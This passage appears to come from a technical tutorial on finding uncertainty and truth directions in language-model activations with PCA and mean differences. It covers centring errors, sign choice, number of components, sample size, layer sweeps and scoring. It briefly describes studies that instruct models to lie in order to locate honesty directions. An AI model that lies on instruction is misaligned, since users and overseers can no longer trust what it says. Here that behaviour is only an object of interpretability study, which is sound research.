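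On the topic axis, the two prompts always have the same value, so the variance of their difference is 9 + 9 − 9 − 9 = 0. On the wording axis, their values are unrelated, so the variances add up to 3, twice the variance of a single prompt. Imperfectly matched wording therefore becomes more of a problem after subtraction. On the uncertainty axis, the variance is 1 + 1 = 2.

The second moment of the differences is $\mathrm{Cov}(d) + \delta\delta^\top$, so its value along the uncertainty direction is 2 + 4 = 6. The $\delta\delta^\top$ term has weight 1 here, compared with at most 1/4 in the pooled matrix. Uncertainty would therefore be the first component with any gap above 1, whereas pooled PCA requires a gap above 5.7.

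Centring the differences removes $\delta\delta^\top$ and leaves 2, 0 and 3. The first component is then the wording axis, which is orthogonal to the mean difference. If wording had a variance of 0.5 instead of 1.5, the centred values would be 2, 0 and 1, and uncertainty would come first even with its average removed, but only because some pairs differ more in uncertainty than others. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, point out the extreme case, in which every pair differs by the same vector. Centring fails here, in what should be the easiest case, because the centred differences are all zero and there is no first component.

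Reversing about half of the differences at random avoids the problem. Multiplying $d$ by −1 leaves $dd^\top$ unchanged, so the second moments stay at 6, 0 and 3. The average difference becomes roughly zero, so centring has almost nothing to remove. The split doesn't have to be exactly even. In the toy model, wording becomes the first principal component only when more than 93% of the differences point the same way. Because the sign of $d$ doesn't affect $dd^\top$, PCA on uncentred differences requires knowing which prompts are paired, but not which prompt in each pair is uncertain.

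Software can offer the same choice under similar names. *EasySteer* (2025), a framework for steering language models, offers "Center PCA" and "Diff PCA". Center PCA subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both of its activations, which leaves half the difference and its negative. These average to zero, so centring doesn't change them, and the method is equivalent to PCA on uncentred differences. Diff PCA runs PCA on the differences. In the toy model, if the PCA routine centres its input, Center PCA finds the uncertainty direction and Diff PCA finds the wording direction.

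### Centring errors in practice

A developer found a real case of this error in repeng, an open-source library for computing steering vectors. bamdad, in *Two bugs in repeng*, paired one fixed prompt, "Tell me about oceans.", with prompts about many other words and ran the library's PCA on the differences. Because the oceans activation was the same in every pair, subtracting the average difference removed it completely:

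$$(h_{\text{oceans}} - h_i) - (h_{\text{oceans}} - \bar h_{\text{other}}) = -(h_i - \bar h_{\text{other}})$$

Only the variation among the other words was left. The resulting vector matched the first component of the other prompts alone, with an absolute cosine of 1.000 at every layer. When bamdad split the data in half and compared the directions from the two halves, their agreement was only about 0.1 to 0.4 for PCA, but about 0.98 for the mean difference. This is an informal report by one developer, but anyone can check the algebra. A researcher who compared many uncertain prompts with one fixed certain prompt would have the same problem.

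The library also used a faster, randomised version of the singular value decomposition for activations with more than 500 entries, without fixing the random seed. As a result, two runs on identical data gave vectors with a cosine similarity of only 0.52 to 0.90 for weak or abstract concepts. Using the full decomposition fixes this.

Im and Li compared PCA with the mean difference more systematically. They tested seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, including refusal and corrigibility (accepting correction by people), using pairs of texts with the same question but opposite answers. In their plot of the corrigibility activations, the mean difference separated the two groups of texts. The first component of the pair differences did not, because it was nearly at right angles to the direction along which the groups differed. A nuisance difference that changes sign from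 pair to pair may explain this. It would cancel in the average but still add to the second moments, as wording does in the toy model. The texts in each pair ended in different answer letters, which would have had this effect if the letter for the desired behaviour varied between questions.

They also added each vector to the model's activations and counted how often the model chose the answer showing the intended behaviour. On questions with two options, averaged over the seven behaviours, the model chose that answer 75% of the time with the mean difference and 53% with the first component of the pair differences. The size of this advantage is hard to interpret because the PCA vector had length 1 and the mean difference kept its natural length before both were scaled by the same multipliers, up to 3. A second PCA vector, computed from the pooled activations, gave nearly the same results as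 the first on every behaviour, which would be expected if both were too short to have much effect. The plot doesn't depend on vector length, so it is better evidence that PCA found the wrong direction.

Im and Li also prove that the mean difference is the best single vector for moving one group onto the other, if the error is the average squared distance between each shifted activation and its partner. This follows because the mean minimises average squared error. The proof doesn't establish which direction best separates the groups, because that also depends on how much the activations vary along each direction.

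An unreviewed preprint by Alieksieienko reports an uncertainty direction from PCA that is nearly orthogonal to the mean difference. Either a dominant nuisance axis or mean-centring could produce that result. Running PCA on pair differences remains common. *VISPA* (2026), which steers models towards chosen human values, uses the first component of such differences as one of its baselines.

### Where centring helps: Burns and colleagues

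Burns, Ye and colleagues successfully used centred pair differences in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) because their pairs had a different structure. They tested whether the right answer to a yes-or-no question can be found from a model's activations without using labelled answers. They turned each question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", so that one was true and the other false. They then saved an activation for each text.

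Suppose changing the last word from "No" to "Yes" shifts the activation by 10 along one axis, and changing the answer from false to true shifts it by 2 along another. The "Yes" activation minus the "No" activation is then (10, 2) for "Are cats mammals?" and (10, −2) for "Is 22+59=237?", where the right answer is no. Over many such questions, half with each answer, the second moments are 100 and 4, so the first component of uncentred PCA would be the difference between the words "Yes" and "No". Subtracting the average difference, (10, 0), leaves variances of 0 and 4, so the first component then lies along the truth axis.

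Centring removes any difference that is the same in every pair. Here it removes the difference in the final word, but if every pair ran from certain to uncertain, it would remove the difference in uncertainty. Burns and colleagues centred the activations by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No". They also balanced the answers, which matters because centring keeps the truth difference only if its sign varies between questions. If 90% of the answers in the toy example were yes, the variance along the truth axis would fall from 4 to 1.44.

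The PCA method of Burns and colleagues takes the first component of the centred differences and splits the questions at zero along it. They tested it on six models and ten datasets covering topics such as sentiment, common sense and reading comprehension. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. The table compares the PCA method with three others. One takes the answer from the model's output probabilities, adjusted so that both answers are equally common. Contrast-consistent search, the main method of the paper, looks for a direction for which the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Logistic regression learns from labelled answers, and Burns and colleagues treat it as an upper limit.

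| Method | Uses labels to find the direction | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | No direction | 67.2% |
| First component of centred differences | No | 70.1% |
| Contrast-consistent search | No | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 83.7% |

PCA did slightly better than the output probabilities but was 13.6 points below the classifier with labels. Its accuracy ranged from 60.8% for GPT-J to 78.8% for UnifiedQA. GPT-J is the only one of the six models that generates text one token at a time without a separate encoder, so its lower accuracy may be more relevant to present-day chat models. These results are all about whether an answer is true, and the experiment didn't test whether a model was uncertain.

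Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, argues that the pairs deserve most of the credit, since plain PCA comes so close to the specialised method. Part of the reason is that the two methods reward similar things. After centring, the variance of the differences along a direction is

$$\mathbb{E}[a^2] + \mathbb{E}[b^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[ab]$$

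where $a$ and $b$ are the scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts. The squared terms are large when the scores are far from zero, and the last term is large when a statement and its negation get opposite scores. Emmons also traces the idea back to Bolukbasi and colleagues, who in 2016 ran PCA on ten differences between word vectors, such as "she" minus "he", to find a gender direction. The first component accounted for far more variance than the others, though ten pairs are very few.

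*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the original method as implicitly assuming that truth is the largest difference left after the effect of the final word is removed. The algebra doesn't guarantee this, and the paper notes that the next most prominent feature may be something other than knowledge. A researcher makes the same assumption when taking the first component of any contrast set to be uncertainty.

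### Linear artificial tomography

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) turned PCA on differences into a general method for finding concepts such as truthfulness, risk or happiness. The paper calls this method linear artificial tomography, by analogy with brain scans. The researcher places each text in a template that names the concept. For truthfulness, the template includes "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer" and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". The analysis uses the activation at the last token.

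The researcher then splits the texts into pairs, usually 5 to 128 of them, and subtracts one activation from the other in each pair. Rescaling the differences to a common length prevents a few unusually large ones from dominating the result. The first principal component of the rescaled differences is the "reading vector", and a new text's score is the projection of its activation onto that vector.

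By default, the pairs are random and unlabeled. In the three-axis example, random pairing without rescaling would give second moments of 4, 18 and 3, exactly twice the pooled variances. Topic would again come first, because two randomly chosen prompts usually have different topics. Zou and colleagues report that differences can work better when the texts in each pair differ only in the target concept, as the algebra predicts. Their template probably helps too. After "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is", the model has to predict a word describing truthfulness, so activations at that position are likely to vary more along the truthfulness axis than after the bare text.

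Zou and colleagues study what they call functions, such as lying, by pairing the same text with two versions of an instruction, for example one asking the model to pretend to be honest and one asking it to pretend to be dishonest. They compute the difference between the activations for each pair and multiply every second difference by −1. Centring would otherwise remove the average difference between honesty and dishonesty, but the alternating signs bring the average close to zero, so that difference stays in the data. An uncertainty study with matched prompts could use the same step.

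Zou and colleagues tested the recipe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, by using it to choose the one true answer from several options. Averaged over three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat, picking the answer with the highest output probability had an accuracy of 32.3%, and asking the model to rate each answer's truthfulness had an accuracy of 47.2%. The reading vectors reached between 56.8% and 60.7%, depending on which texts they came from, and one set had only five texts, all written by a model. The advantage was smaller for the 13-billion-parameter model, where the ratings reached 50.3% and the reading vectors 49.6% to 54.2%. They also used a few labelled examples to choose the layer and the sign.

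Another of their experiments comes closer to uncertainty. They took pairs of events, one more probable than the other, and used 50 pairs to find a direction and another 25 to choose the layer. The more probable event scored higher in 92.6% of new pairs. But the score reflects the probability of an event described in the text. A model can be confident that an event is unlikely, so the result doesn't show that the same direction would reveal whether the model can answer a question.

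Adapting the template to uncertainty would create a similar problem. If the prompt ends with "The amount of uncertainty in the answer to this question is", the activation may mainly reflect the word the model is about to write, such as "high" or "low". The score could then provide little information beyond what we would get by asking the model for its confidence.

### Fixing the sign

If $v$ is a principal component, so is $-v$, because the variance along both is the same. PCA software returns one of them arbitrarily. The sign doesn't change the subspace, but it determines whether a high score means uncertain or certain. Reversing the sign of a direction changes an AUC of 0.9 to 0.1.

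A few labelled prompts are enough to choose the component's sign when the direction is strong. *EasySteer* projects both groups onto the component and reverses it if the positive group has the lower average. EleutherAI chooses the sign that gives the higher AUC on labelled examples. Zou and colleagues also compare the scores with labels, although they find the direction without them. If several components go into the score, each needs its own sign, unless the score uses only squared values. A component that tracks topic has no right sign, so any sign chosen using labels is due to chance.

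The labels must come from prompts outside the test set. Burns and colleagues instead reported the better of the two accuracies on each test set, for simplicity. That figure can never fall below 50%. With 400 test questions, random guessing would score about 52% on average, so the effect is small, but it can only raise the reported accuracy.

They also describe a way to fix the sign without labels. If two statements have scores on opposite sides of zero, one must be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" makes a false statement, so the side where the combined statement falls is the false side. This requires the model to represent the combined statement correctly. Uncertainty has no equally simple rule. Joining a question the model can answer to one it can't gives a pair it can't fully answer, but the new prompt is also longer, which could affect its score.

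### What PCA adds to the mean difference

If the researcher already knows which prompts are uncertain, subtracting one group's average from the other's is simpler than PCA. In the three-axis example, the mean difference is (2, 0, 0), which points along the uncertainty axis. This method doesn't require matched pairs as long as topic and wording balance out across the groups, and the order of subtraction determines the sign of the result.

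EleutherAI compared the two approaches on models trained to answer truthfully when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". The team used easy questions with "Alice" to find a direction, then tested whether it separated true from false in harder questions with "Bob". Averaged over all layers, the AUC was 0.63 for the mean difference, 0.611 for PCA on pair differences, and 0.648 for the best combination of several criteria. The team described all the effects as small. These tests also concerned truth rather than uncertainty.

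PCA has a clearer advantage when there is more than one uncertainty direction. Suppose half of the pairs contain an invented name, which shifts the activation by 2 along axis A, and the other half contain an ambiguous question, which shifts it by 2 along axis B. The mean difference is (1, 1). Both kinds of uncertainty shift the projection onto this direction by the same amount, so it can't distinguish them. The uncentred differences have a second moment of 2 along each axis, so the first two PCA components span the plane and preserve the distinction.

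Centring would again change the result. The differences (2, 0) and (0, 2) would become (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and all their variance would lie along the diagonal (0.71, −0.71). On this direction, an invented name scores 1.41 higher than its certain partner, and an ambiguous question scores 1.41 lower than its partner. The component would separate the two kinds of uncertainty from each other, but no single threshold on it could separate both from certainty.

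## How many components, how many prompts, which layer

PCA gives a different set of components at every layer, usually far more than a researcher can use. The researcher has to decide how many components to keep ($k$), how many prompts to collect and which layer to use.

### Explained variance is a poor guide

A common rule keeps enough components to account for a fixed share of the total variance, say 90%. The rule suits compression, where the aim is to rebuild each vector from a few numbers. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives the error of that rebuilding. For a centred activation $z$ and the first $k$ components $V_k$, it is

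$$e(z) = \lVert z - V_kV_k^\top z\rVert^2$$

This is the squared length of the part of $z$ that lies outside the subspace. Keeping the components with the most variance minimizes its average. But a subspace that reconstructs activations well can still miss uncertainty. In the earlier three-axis example, topic alone accounts for 72% of the pooled variance, so a 70% rule would keep only topic and discard uncertainty. A 90% rule would keep all three axes, so it would not reduce the number of dimensions.

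*The Risk Shadow of Principal Component Analysis* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which all the information needed to classify the data lies in directions with negligible variance.

With few prompts, explained variance can't separate signal from noise. Suppose activations have 4,096 entries of pure noise, with a variance of 1 in every direction. Each direction accounts for 0.02% of the true variance, but PCA on 40 such vectors finds chance alignments, so its first component accounts for about 3.0% of the variance in the sample. Adding a real signal along one direction, with 20 times the noise variance in that direction, raises this only to about 3.1%.

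Statisticians can check whether a component is just noise by shuffling each entry of the centred activation vectors separately across the prompts, repeating the PCA and keeping only components with more variance than the shuffled data produce. A component that passes is probably not noise, but it may still reflect the prompts' topics rather than uncertainty.

### A parallel from out-of-distribution detection

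Researchers in out-of-distribution detection, who look for inputs unlike a classifier's training data, have met the same problem. Some of their methods run PCA on the classifier's internal features. Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Out of Distribution Samples using Class Centered Residual Energy*, argue that most of these methods concentrate on high-variance directions, while the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs often lies in the low-variance components that PCA users discard. Their score combines variation in the discarded components with a second score based on the classifier's weights. They report consistent improvements over earlier methods on convolutional and transformer networks. *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also found that unfamiliar samples tend to occupy the low-variance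 part of the feature space.

This is plausible because a small shift stands out along a component where ordinary data hardly vary. If the standard deviation is 10 along one component and 0.1 along another, a shift of 1 is a tenth of a standard deviation on the first and ten standard deviations on the second.

Picking low-variance components isn't a safe rule either. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) hypothesises that changes in the colour of image artefacts lie along high-variance directions, so detectors that give those directions little weight miss them. The parallel with uncertainty is incomplete because these detectors usually fit PCA to familiar inputs alone, whereas a contrast set includes uncertain prompts, and the gap between the two groups can move uncertainty into a higher-variance component.

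### Choosing k with held-out prompts

A better way to choose $k$ is by AUC. The researcher fits PCA on training prompts, fits a simple classifier to the first $k$ scores for each candidate $k$, and computes the AUC on separate validation prompts. If several values of $k$ do about equally well, the smallest is the easiest to interpret.

The researcher can also rank components by their individual AUC instead of their variance, since component 7 may separate the labels better than component 1. But when there are many components, one can score well by chance. If 50 components contain no information about the labels and the validation set has 20 prompts of each kind, the best component will have an AUC of about 0.73 when the researcher chooses each component's sign to put its AUC above 0.5. The researcher can only tell whether the chosen component really separates the labels by testing it on prompts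 that weren't used to choose it.

Another baseline is to replace the $k$ components with $k$ random directions and repeat everything else, including training the classifier. The resulting AUC can be well above 0.5, because a random subspace contains on average a share $k/d$ of the squared length of the difference between the group means, where $d$ is the number of entries in each activation vector. Suppose $d$ is 4,096, noise is equal in all directions and the gap between the groups is large enough for a near-perfect AUC along the true direction. The best direction inside a random 32-dimensional subspace then gives an AUC of about 0.65, and inside a random 256-dimensional one about 0.87. A researcher who keeps 256 components and reports 0.87 may therefore have done no better than random directions would. Real activations have unequal noise, so the control needs to be run on the actual data.

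### What "The Confidence Manifold" found about correctness

The most detailed test of $k$ concerns correctness rather than uncertainty, and it doesn't use PCA. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. They gave eleven models, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, each question followed by one of its answers, and saved the activation at the last token. The label records whether the supplied answer is right, and the activation comes after the answer instead of before it. They used five-fold cross-validation, which meant splitting the questions into five groups and testing on each group after training on the other four.

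They reduced the activations with partial least squares (PLS). PLS finds the direction whose scores have the greatest covariance with the labels. With a yes-or-no label, the first PLS direction is just the mean difference, because

$$\sum_i (y_i - p)(h_i - \bar h) = n\,p(1-p)\,\delta$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 or 0, $p$ is the share of ones among the $n$ activations, and $\delta$ is again the mean difference. PLS then removes the part of the activations that the first score can predict and repeats the calculation on what remains. The table gives the AUC for six of the eleven models.

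| Model | 1 dimension | 3 | 5 | 8 | 32 | Best k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.758 | 0.746 | 0.720 | 0.621 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.817 | 0.861 | 0.856 | 0.830 | 0.751 | 3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.814 | 0.858 | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.810 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.860 | 0.899 | 0.902 | 0.899 | 0.849 | 4 or 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.895 | 0.929 | 0.923 | 0.910 | 0.890 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.949 | 0.943 | 0.939 | 2 to 4 |

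All eleven models did best with 2 to 8 dimensions. GPT-2's score fell from 0.76 at 3 dimensions to 0.62 at 32, but the 14-billion-parameter model's score fell by only 0.012, less than the variation between its test groups. The best number of dimensions also varied for the same model. For Qwen2-7B it was 5 in the main experiment, 12 in a second experiment on the same questions, and 2, 3 and 5 on three other question sets.

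Cho and colleagues conclude that the correctness signal occupies a few dimensions, but their other results suggest that one well-estimated direction may be enough. They computed the average activation of each class, called its centroid, in the eight-dimensional PLS space and classified each answer by the nearer centroid. This worked about as well as a trained linear classifier. For Mistral-7B, the centroid method scored 0.897 and the linear classifier 0.890, and the two methods differed by at most 0.02 in any of nine models. With two centroids, only an answer's position along the line joining them affects its classification. The extra PLS dimensions may therefore help by correcting the mean difference for correlated noise, rather than by adding separate parts of correctness. With too many dimensions, PLS starts to fit chance patterns in the training answers, which would explain the decline.

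On either reading, the peak at 2 to 8 components doesn't transfer to PCA. PLS orders directions by their relation to the label, while PCA orders them by variance, so PCA might need 40 components to include a direction that PLS finds with three. The paper says that PLS outperforms unsupervised dimension reduction, which would include PCA, but it gives no PCA figures. Its appendix on linear alternatives compares PLS only with the mean difference and linear discriminant analysis, both of which use labels.

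The closest evidence comes from five features computed without labels, including the activation's length and its distance from the nearest cluster. They had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.62 in three models. One feature, the reconstruction error of an autoencoder (a network that compresses activations and rebuilds them), had AUCs of 0.53 to 0.56. It is similar to PCA's reconstruction error, but it measures the information lost in compression, which PCA scores don't capture.

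The mean difference in the full activation space had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.91 across nine models. These values match a set of one-dimensional PLS results in the same paper to three decimals for every model, as the formula predicts. They also depend on first dividing each activation entry by its standard deviation. Without this rescaling, GPT-2's AUC drops to 0.47 because a few entries with very large values dominate the distances. Such entries can also dominate PCA. Rescaling solves that problem but changes the variances and therefore the order of the components, so it is worth running PCA both with and without rescaling.

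### How many prompts

A direction found from a few prompts contains sampling error. The spiked-covariance model, a standard model in the theory of random matrices, predicts how much. It assumes one real signal direction plus independent noise with the same variance in all $d$ directions. Suppose a researcher has $n$ matched pairs and runs uncentred PCA on their differences. Let $g = d/n$, and let $s$ be the signal-to-noise ratio: the squared length of the true mean difference divided by the variance of the noise in any one direction. For large $d$ and $n$, the squared cosine between the found direction and the true one is approximately

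$$\cos^2_{\text{PCA}} = \frac{1 - g/s^2}{1 + g/s} \quad (s > \sqrt{g}), \qquad \cos^2_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{1 + g/s}$$

A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. To derive the formula for the mean difference, we measure lengths in units where the noise variance is 1. Averaging $n$ differences leaves noise with variance $1/n$ in each of $d$ directions, so the noise has squared length of about $d/n = g$. The signal has squared length $s$, which is a share $s/(s+g)$ of the total squared length. The formula for PCA has the extra loss in its numerator because PCA doesn't use the knowledge that all the differences run from certain to uncertain.

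With 4,096 entries and 40 pairs, $g$ is 102.4. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20, the squared cosine is 0.744/6.12 = 0.12 for PCA and 1/6.12 = 0.16 for the mean difference, so the cosines are about 0.35 and 0.40. The next table shows how the cosines change with the number of pairs and the strength of the signal.

| Pairs | PCA, s = 20 | Mean difference, s = 20 | PCA, s = 5 | Mean difference, s = 5 |
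|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The zero reflects a threshold at $s = \sqrt{g}$, below which the first component is essentially unrelated to the signal. *Data Field Theory* (2026) explains that, for PCA in general, noise alone produces a continuous range of variances, and PCA can detect a signal once its variance rises above that range. The mean difference has no such threshold, but PCA needs more than $d/s^2$ pairs, which is 11 pairs when $s$ is 20 and 164 when $s$ is 5.

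A direction can classify well even when its cosine with the true direction is only 0.35. If the two prompts in each pair have independent, normally distributed noise, the AUC on new prompts is $\Phi(c\sqrt{s})$, where $c$ is the cosine and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the worked example, this gives 0.94 for PCA and 0.96 for the mean difference. Two researchers with different sets of 40 pairs could therefore both report an AUC of 0.94 from PCA directions whose cosine with each other is only about 0.12. A high AUC doesn't show that a direction is accurate, which matters when researchers compare directions or use them for steering.

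Real activations don't have equal noise in all directions. A few entries are enormous, and variation in topic or wording is concentrated in some directions. The mean difference copes with this fairly well, because its error depends mainly on the total noise. If $T$ is the variance of the pair differences summed over all directions, the squared cosine is about

$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + T/n}$$

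PCA can fail completely. When a nuisance direction has more variance than the signal, extra prompts only make the wrong answer more precise.

A researcher can measure the sampling error by splitting the pairs in half and comparing the directions from each half. Henry did this in *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) for mean differences between sentences that express a concept and sentences that don't, with about 250 pairs for each of 17 concepts. The average cosine between halves was 0.97 across seven models. By the formula above, this corresponds to total noise of about 4 times the squared mean difference, compared with 205 times in the worked example, so these contrasts were very clear. Even so, Gemma-2-2B reached only 0.76. In the informal repeng test described earlier, PCA directions agreed much less than mean differences did, although the centring error also affected that PCA.

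When a researcher keeps several components, the subspace they span can be more stable than the individual components. If two components have nearly equal variances, such as 3.0 and 2.9, a new sample of prompts can rotate both within the plane they share. When comparing results from two halves of the prompts, the researcher should then compare the planes rather than the individual components.

The number of labelled examples also had a large effect on correctness detection. For Qwen2-7B, Cho and colleagues fitted both the PLS subspace and the centroids to small balanced samples of TruthfulQA answers. The AUC rose from 0.64 with 10 labelled answers to 0.83 with 50, 0.87 with 100 and 0.91 with 400.

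### Which layer

Researchers usually choose the layer with a sweep, in which they save the activations at every layer, repeat the procedure for each and plot the AUC against depth. The best layer varies between models, so the one that works best in one model does not reliably predict the best in another. In the correctness experiments, it was the last layer for the three GPT-2 models and a middle or later layer for the instruction-tuned ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC rose from 0.59 at the first layer to 0.92 at layer 16 of 32, then fell to 0.87 at the last. The best layers for the medical ambiguity probes of Liu and colleagues also varied widely, even among models of similar size.

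The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of $k$. In one model, with $k$ fixed at 5, the AUC ranged from 0.52 at the first layer to 0.92 at layer 23. With the layer fixed at 23, it ranged only from 0.86 with one dimension to 0.92 with five. Cho and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the layer first. They also state that the layer has 11 times the effect of $k$, but this figure is less useful because it includes the first layer, which nobody would choose.

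The direction also changes with depth. Henry computed the mean difference at every layer for his 17 concepts in 29 models. He plotted how well each concept's two groups of sentences separated at each layer, and divided the layers into segments around the peaks of that curve. The average cosine between the directions at the start and end of a segment was 0.285. Sampling error is unlikely to explain such a low value, because the split-half agreement was 0.97. However, he measured that agreement at the peaks, and directions at the start of a segment are harder to estimate. One of the concepts was certainty, but its sentence pairs concerned the certainty a sentence expressed, not whether the model could answer a question.

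Classifiers trained to predict correctness show a similar pattern. Cho and colleagues compared the classifier directions of different layers. Averaged over models, the similarity was 0.81 between layers in the last 30% of a model's depth, 0.58 between layers in the middle 40%, and 0.18 between early and later layers. A researcher who has found a direction at layer 10 therefore has to find it again at layer 25 rather than reuse it.

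How a direction rotates across layers can also depend on the instructions. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave models true and false statements and told them either to be honest or to lie. They found a direction separating true from false under each instruction, and the two directions rotated away from each other across the layers. If uncertainty directions do the same, a direction found with one system prompt may work less well with another, especially in later layers.

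Henry's results favour later layers in general, with no special advantage for the layer where the direction stops rotating. Henry removed the direction from the activations and measured how much of the separation between the two groups survived at the final layer. Removing it at the end of the rotation left less separation than removing it at the peak in 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept, or 69%. But the later removal also gives the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the difference. Compared with other layers at matched depth, the layers where rotation ends did better only 53% of the time, no better than chance. Henry had concluded the opposite in the first version of the preprint because of a faulty control.

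### Nested cross-validation

A sweep over 32 layers and ten values of $k$ compares 320 settings. If the researcher picks the setting with the highest AUC on the test prompts and reports that AUC, it will be too high, because the setting came first partly by luck. If no layer contained any information about uncertainty and the test set had 50 prompts of each kind, the best of 32 independent layers would still have an AUC of about 0.62. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is smaller, but trying many values of $k$ increases it.

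Nested cross-validation avoids the problem by keeping the choice and the test apart:

1. Split the prompts into five groups, with both members of each pair in the same group, and set one group aside.
2. Within the other four groups, run an inner cross-validation over all layers and values of $k$, and choose the best setting.
3. Refit the PCA on all four groups with that setting, and compute the AUC once on the group set aside.
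4. Repeat with each group set aside in turn, and average the five AUCs.

The average estimates how well the whole procedure, including the selection step, works on new prompts. The selected layer may differ across the five rounds, and if the selected layers are far apart, the data don't determine which layer to use.

Cho and colleagues checked for optimistic bias with nested cross-validation and reported none. It gave an AUC of 0.905 for Qwen2-7B, against 0.910 from ordinary cross-validation, and 0.788 for GPT-2-Large, against 0.761. But the inner loop chose only the number of dimensions, $k$, and the ordinary figures used a fixed $k$ of 8, so they had no bias from choosing $k$ to begin with. Cho and colleagues also chose the layers using the same test-group AUCs they reported, which can inflate the results. The inflation is probably 0.01 or 0.02 at most with more than 1,600 answers, but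 it could be much larger with 40 pairs. Avoiding it takes little computation, since the activations are already saved and only the PCA has to be rerun.

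## Turning an activation into a score and a decision

After the researcher chooses a layer and $k$ components, each new prompt gives $k$ coordinates, $z = V_k^\top(h-\bar h)$. To decide whether the model should answer, the researcher must reduce these coordinates to one score and choose a threshold above which a prompt counts as uncertain.

### Five scores

In the formulas below, $v$ is a single direction, $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the length of a vector, and $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

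| Score | Formula | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Signed projection | $v^\top(h-\bar h)$ | Everything at right angles to $v$ |
| Cosine | $v^\top(h-\bar h)\,/\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert$ | The length of the activation |
| Length in the subspace | $\lVert z\rVert = \sqrt{z_1^2+\dots+z_k^2}$ | The sign of every coordinate |
| Share of the whole vector | $\lVert z\rVert^2\,/\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2$ | The signs and the length of the activation |
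| Logistic regression | $\sigma(b_0+b_1z_1+\dots+b_kz_k)$ | All but one direction in the subspace |

The next table applies the first four formulas to activations with three entries. The first two axes span the subspace, and $v$ is the first axis.

| Centred activation | Signed projection | Cosine | Length | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 4) | 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.36 |
| (−3, 0, 4) | −3 | −0.6 | 3 | 0.36 |
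| (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| (6, 0, 8) | 6 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.36 |

If uncertainty increases along the first axis, a coordinate of 3 belongs to a very uncertain prompt and −3 to a very certain one, but both have a length of 3. Length is a useful score only if certain prompts lie near the centre and uncertain ones lie far from it in any direction. The weakness of the cosine and the share is that they also depend on the third axis, which lies outside the subspace. A prompt on an unusual topic may have an activation with a large component outside the subspace, which lowers its share and brings its cosine closer to zero.

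Logistic regression keeps the signs and learns a weight for each coordinate from labelled prompts. The weighted sum is a projection onto a single direction, $V_k b$, so using several coordinates allows a better choice of direction, but the boundary stays linear. With only one coordinate, the regression can't improve the ranking. *Streaming Epistemic Geometry in Large Language Models*, an unreviewed preprint from March 2026, fits a logistic classifier to the projection score of the first generated token. Such a classifier supplies a threshold and a probability, but the projection score determines its AUC.

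Cho and colleagues also turned the distances to their two centroids, $\mu_c$ for correct answers and $\mu_i$ for incorrect ones, into a score:

$$\text{conf}(z) = \frac{e^{-\lVert z-\mu_c\rVert}}{e^{-\lVert z-\mu_c\rVert}+e^{-\lVert z-\mu_i\rVert}} = \sigma\big(\lVert z-\mu_i\rVert-\lVert z-\mu_c\rVert\big)$$

If the centroids are 2 apart, an answer at $\mu_c$ scores 0.88. If we move it 10 units at right angles to the line between the centroids, the score drops to 0.55, although the answer's position along that line hasn't changed. The score also depends on the scale of the activations. Dividing every activation by 10 would also lower the score of an answer at $\mu_c$ to 0.55, so a score of 0.88 doesn't mean an 88% chance of being correct.

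### Which average to subtract

Subtracting a different average shifts every signed projection score by the same constant, so the AUC stays the same and only the threshold has to change. If the score is a length instead, the choice of average can determine whether it works at all.

On the uncertainty axis of the earlier three-axis example, the two groups had normally distributed scores with averages 2 apart and a standard deviation of 1, which gave an AUC of 0.92. Subtracting the overall average of a balanced contrast set puts the group averages at −1 and 1, so the length of the projection, which ignores sign, has an AUC of exactly 0.5. Subtracting the average certain activation puts the group averages at 0 and 2, and the AUC of the length rises to 0.86. This is still below 0.92 because some prompts in the certain group have large negative scores, which become large lengths.

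The researcher also has to save the average with the direction. If the software computed a new average for each batch of prompts, a batch containing only uncertain prompts would have an average score of zero, and about half of them would look certain.

### What vector length does to a raw score

A projection is proportional to the length of the activation, so if two activations point the same way and one is twice as long, its raw score is twice as high. Multiplying every activation by the same factor wouldn't change the ranking, but it would make a threshold chosen earlier wrong. The ranking can change if activation lengths differ between prompts, for example if prompts in one format have longer activations.

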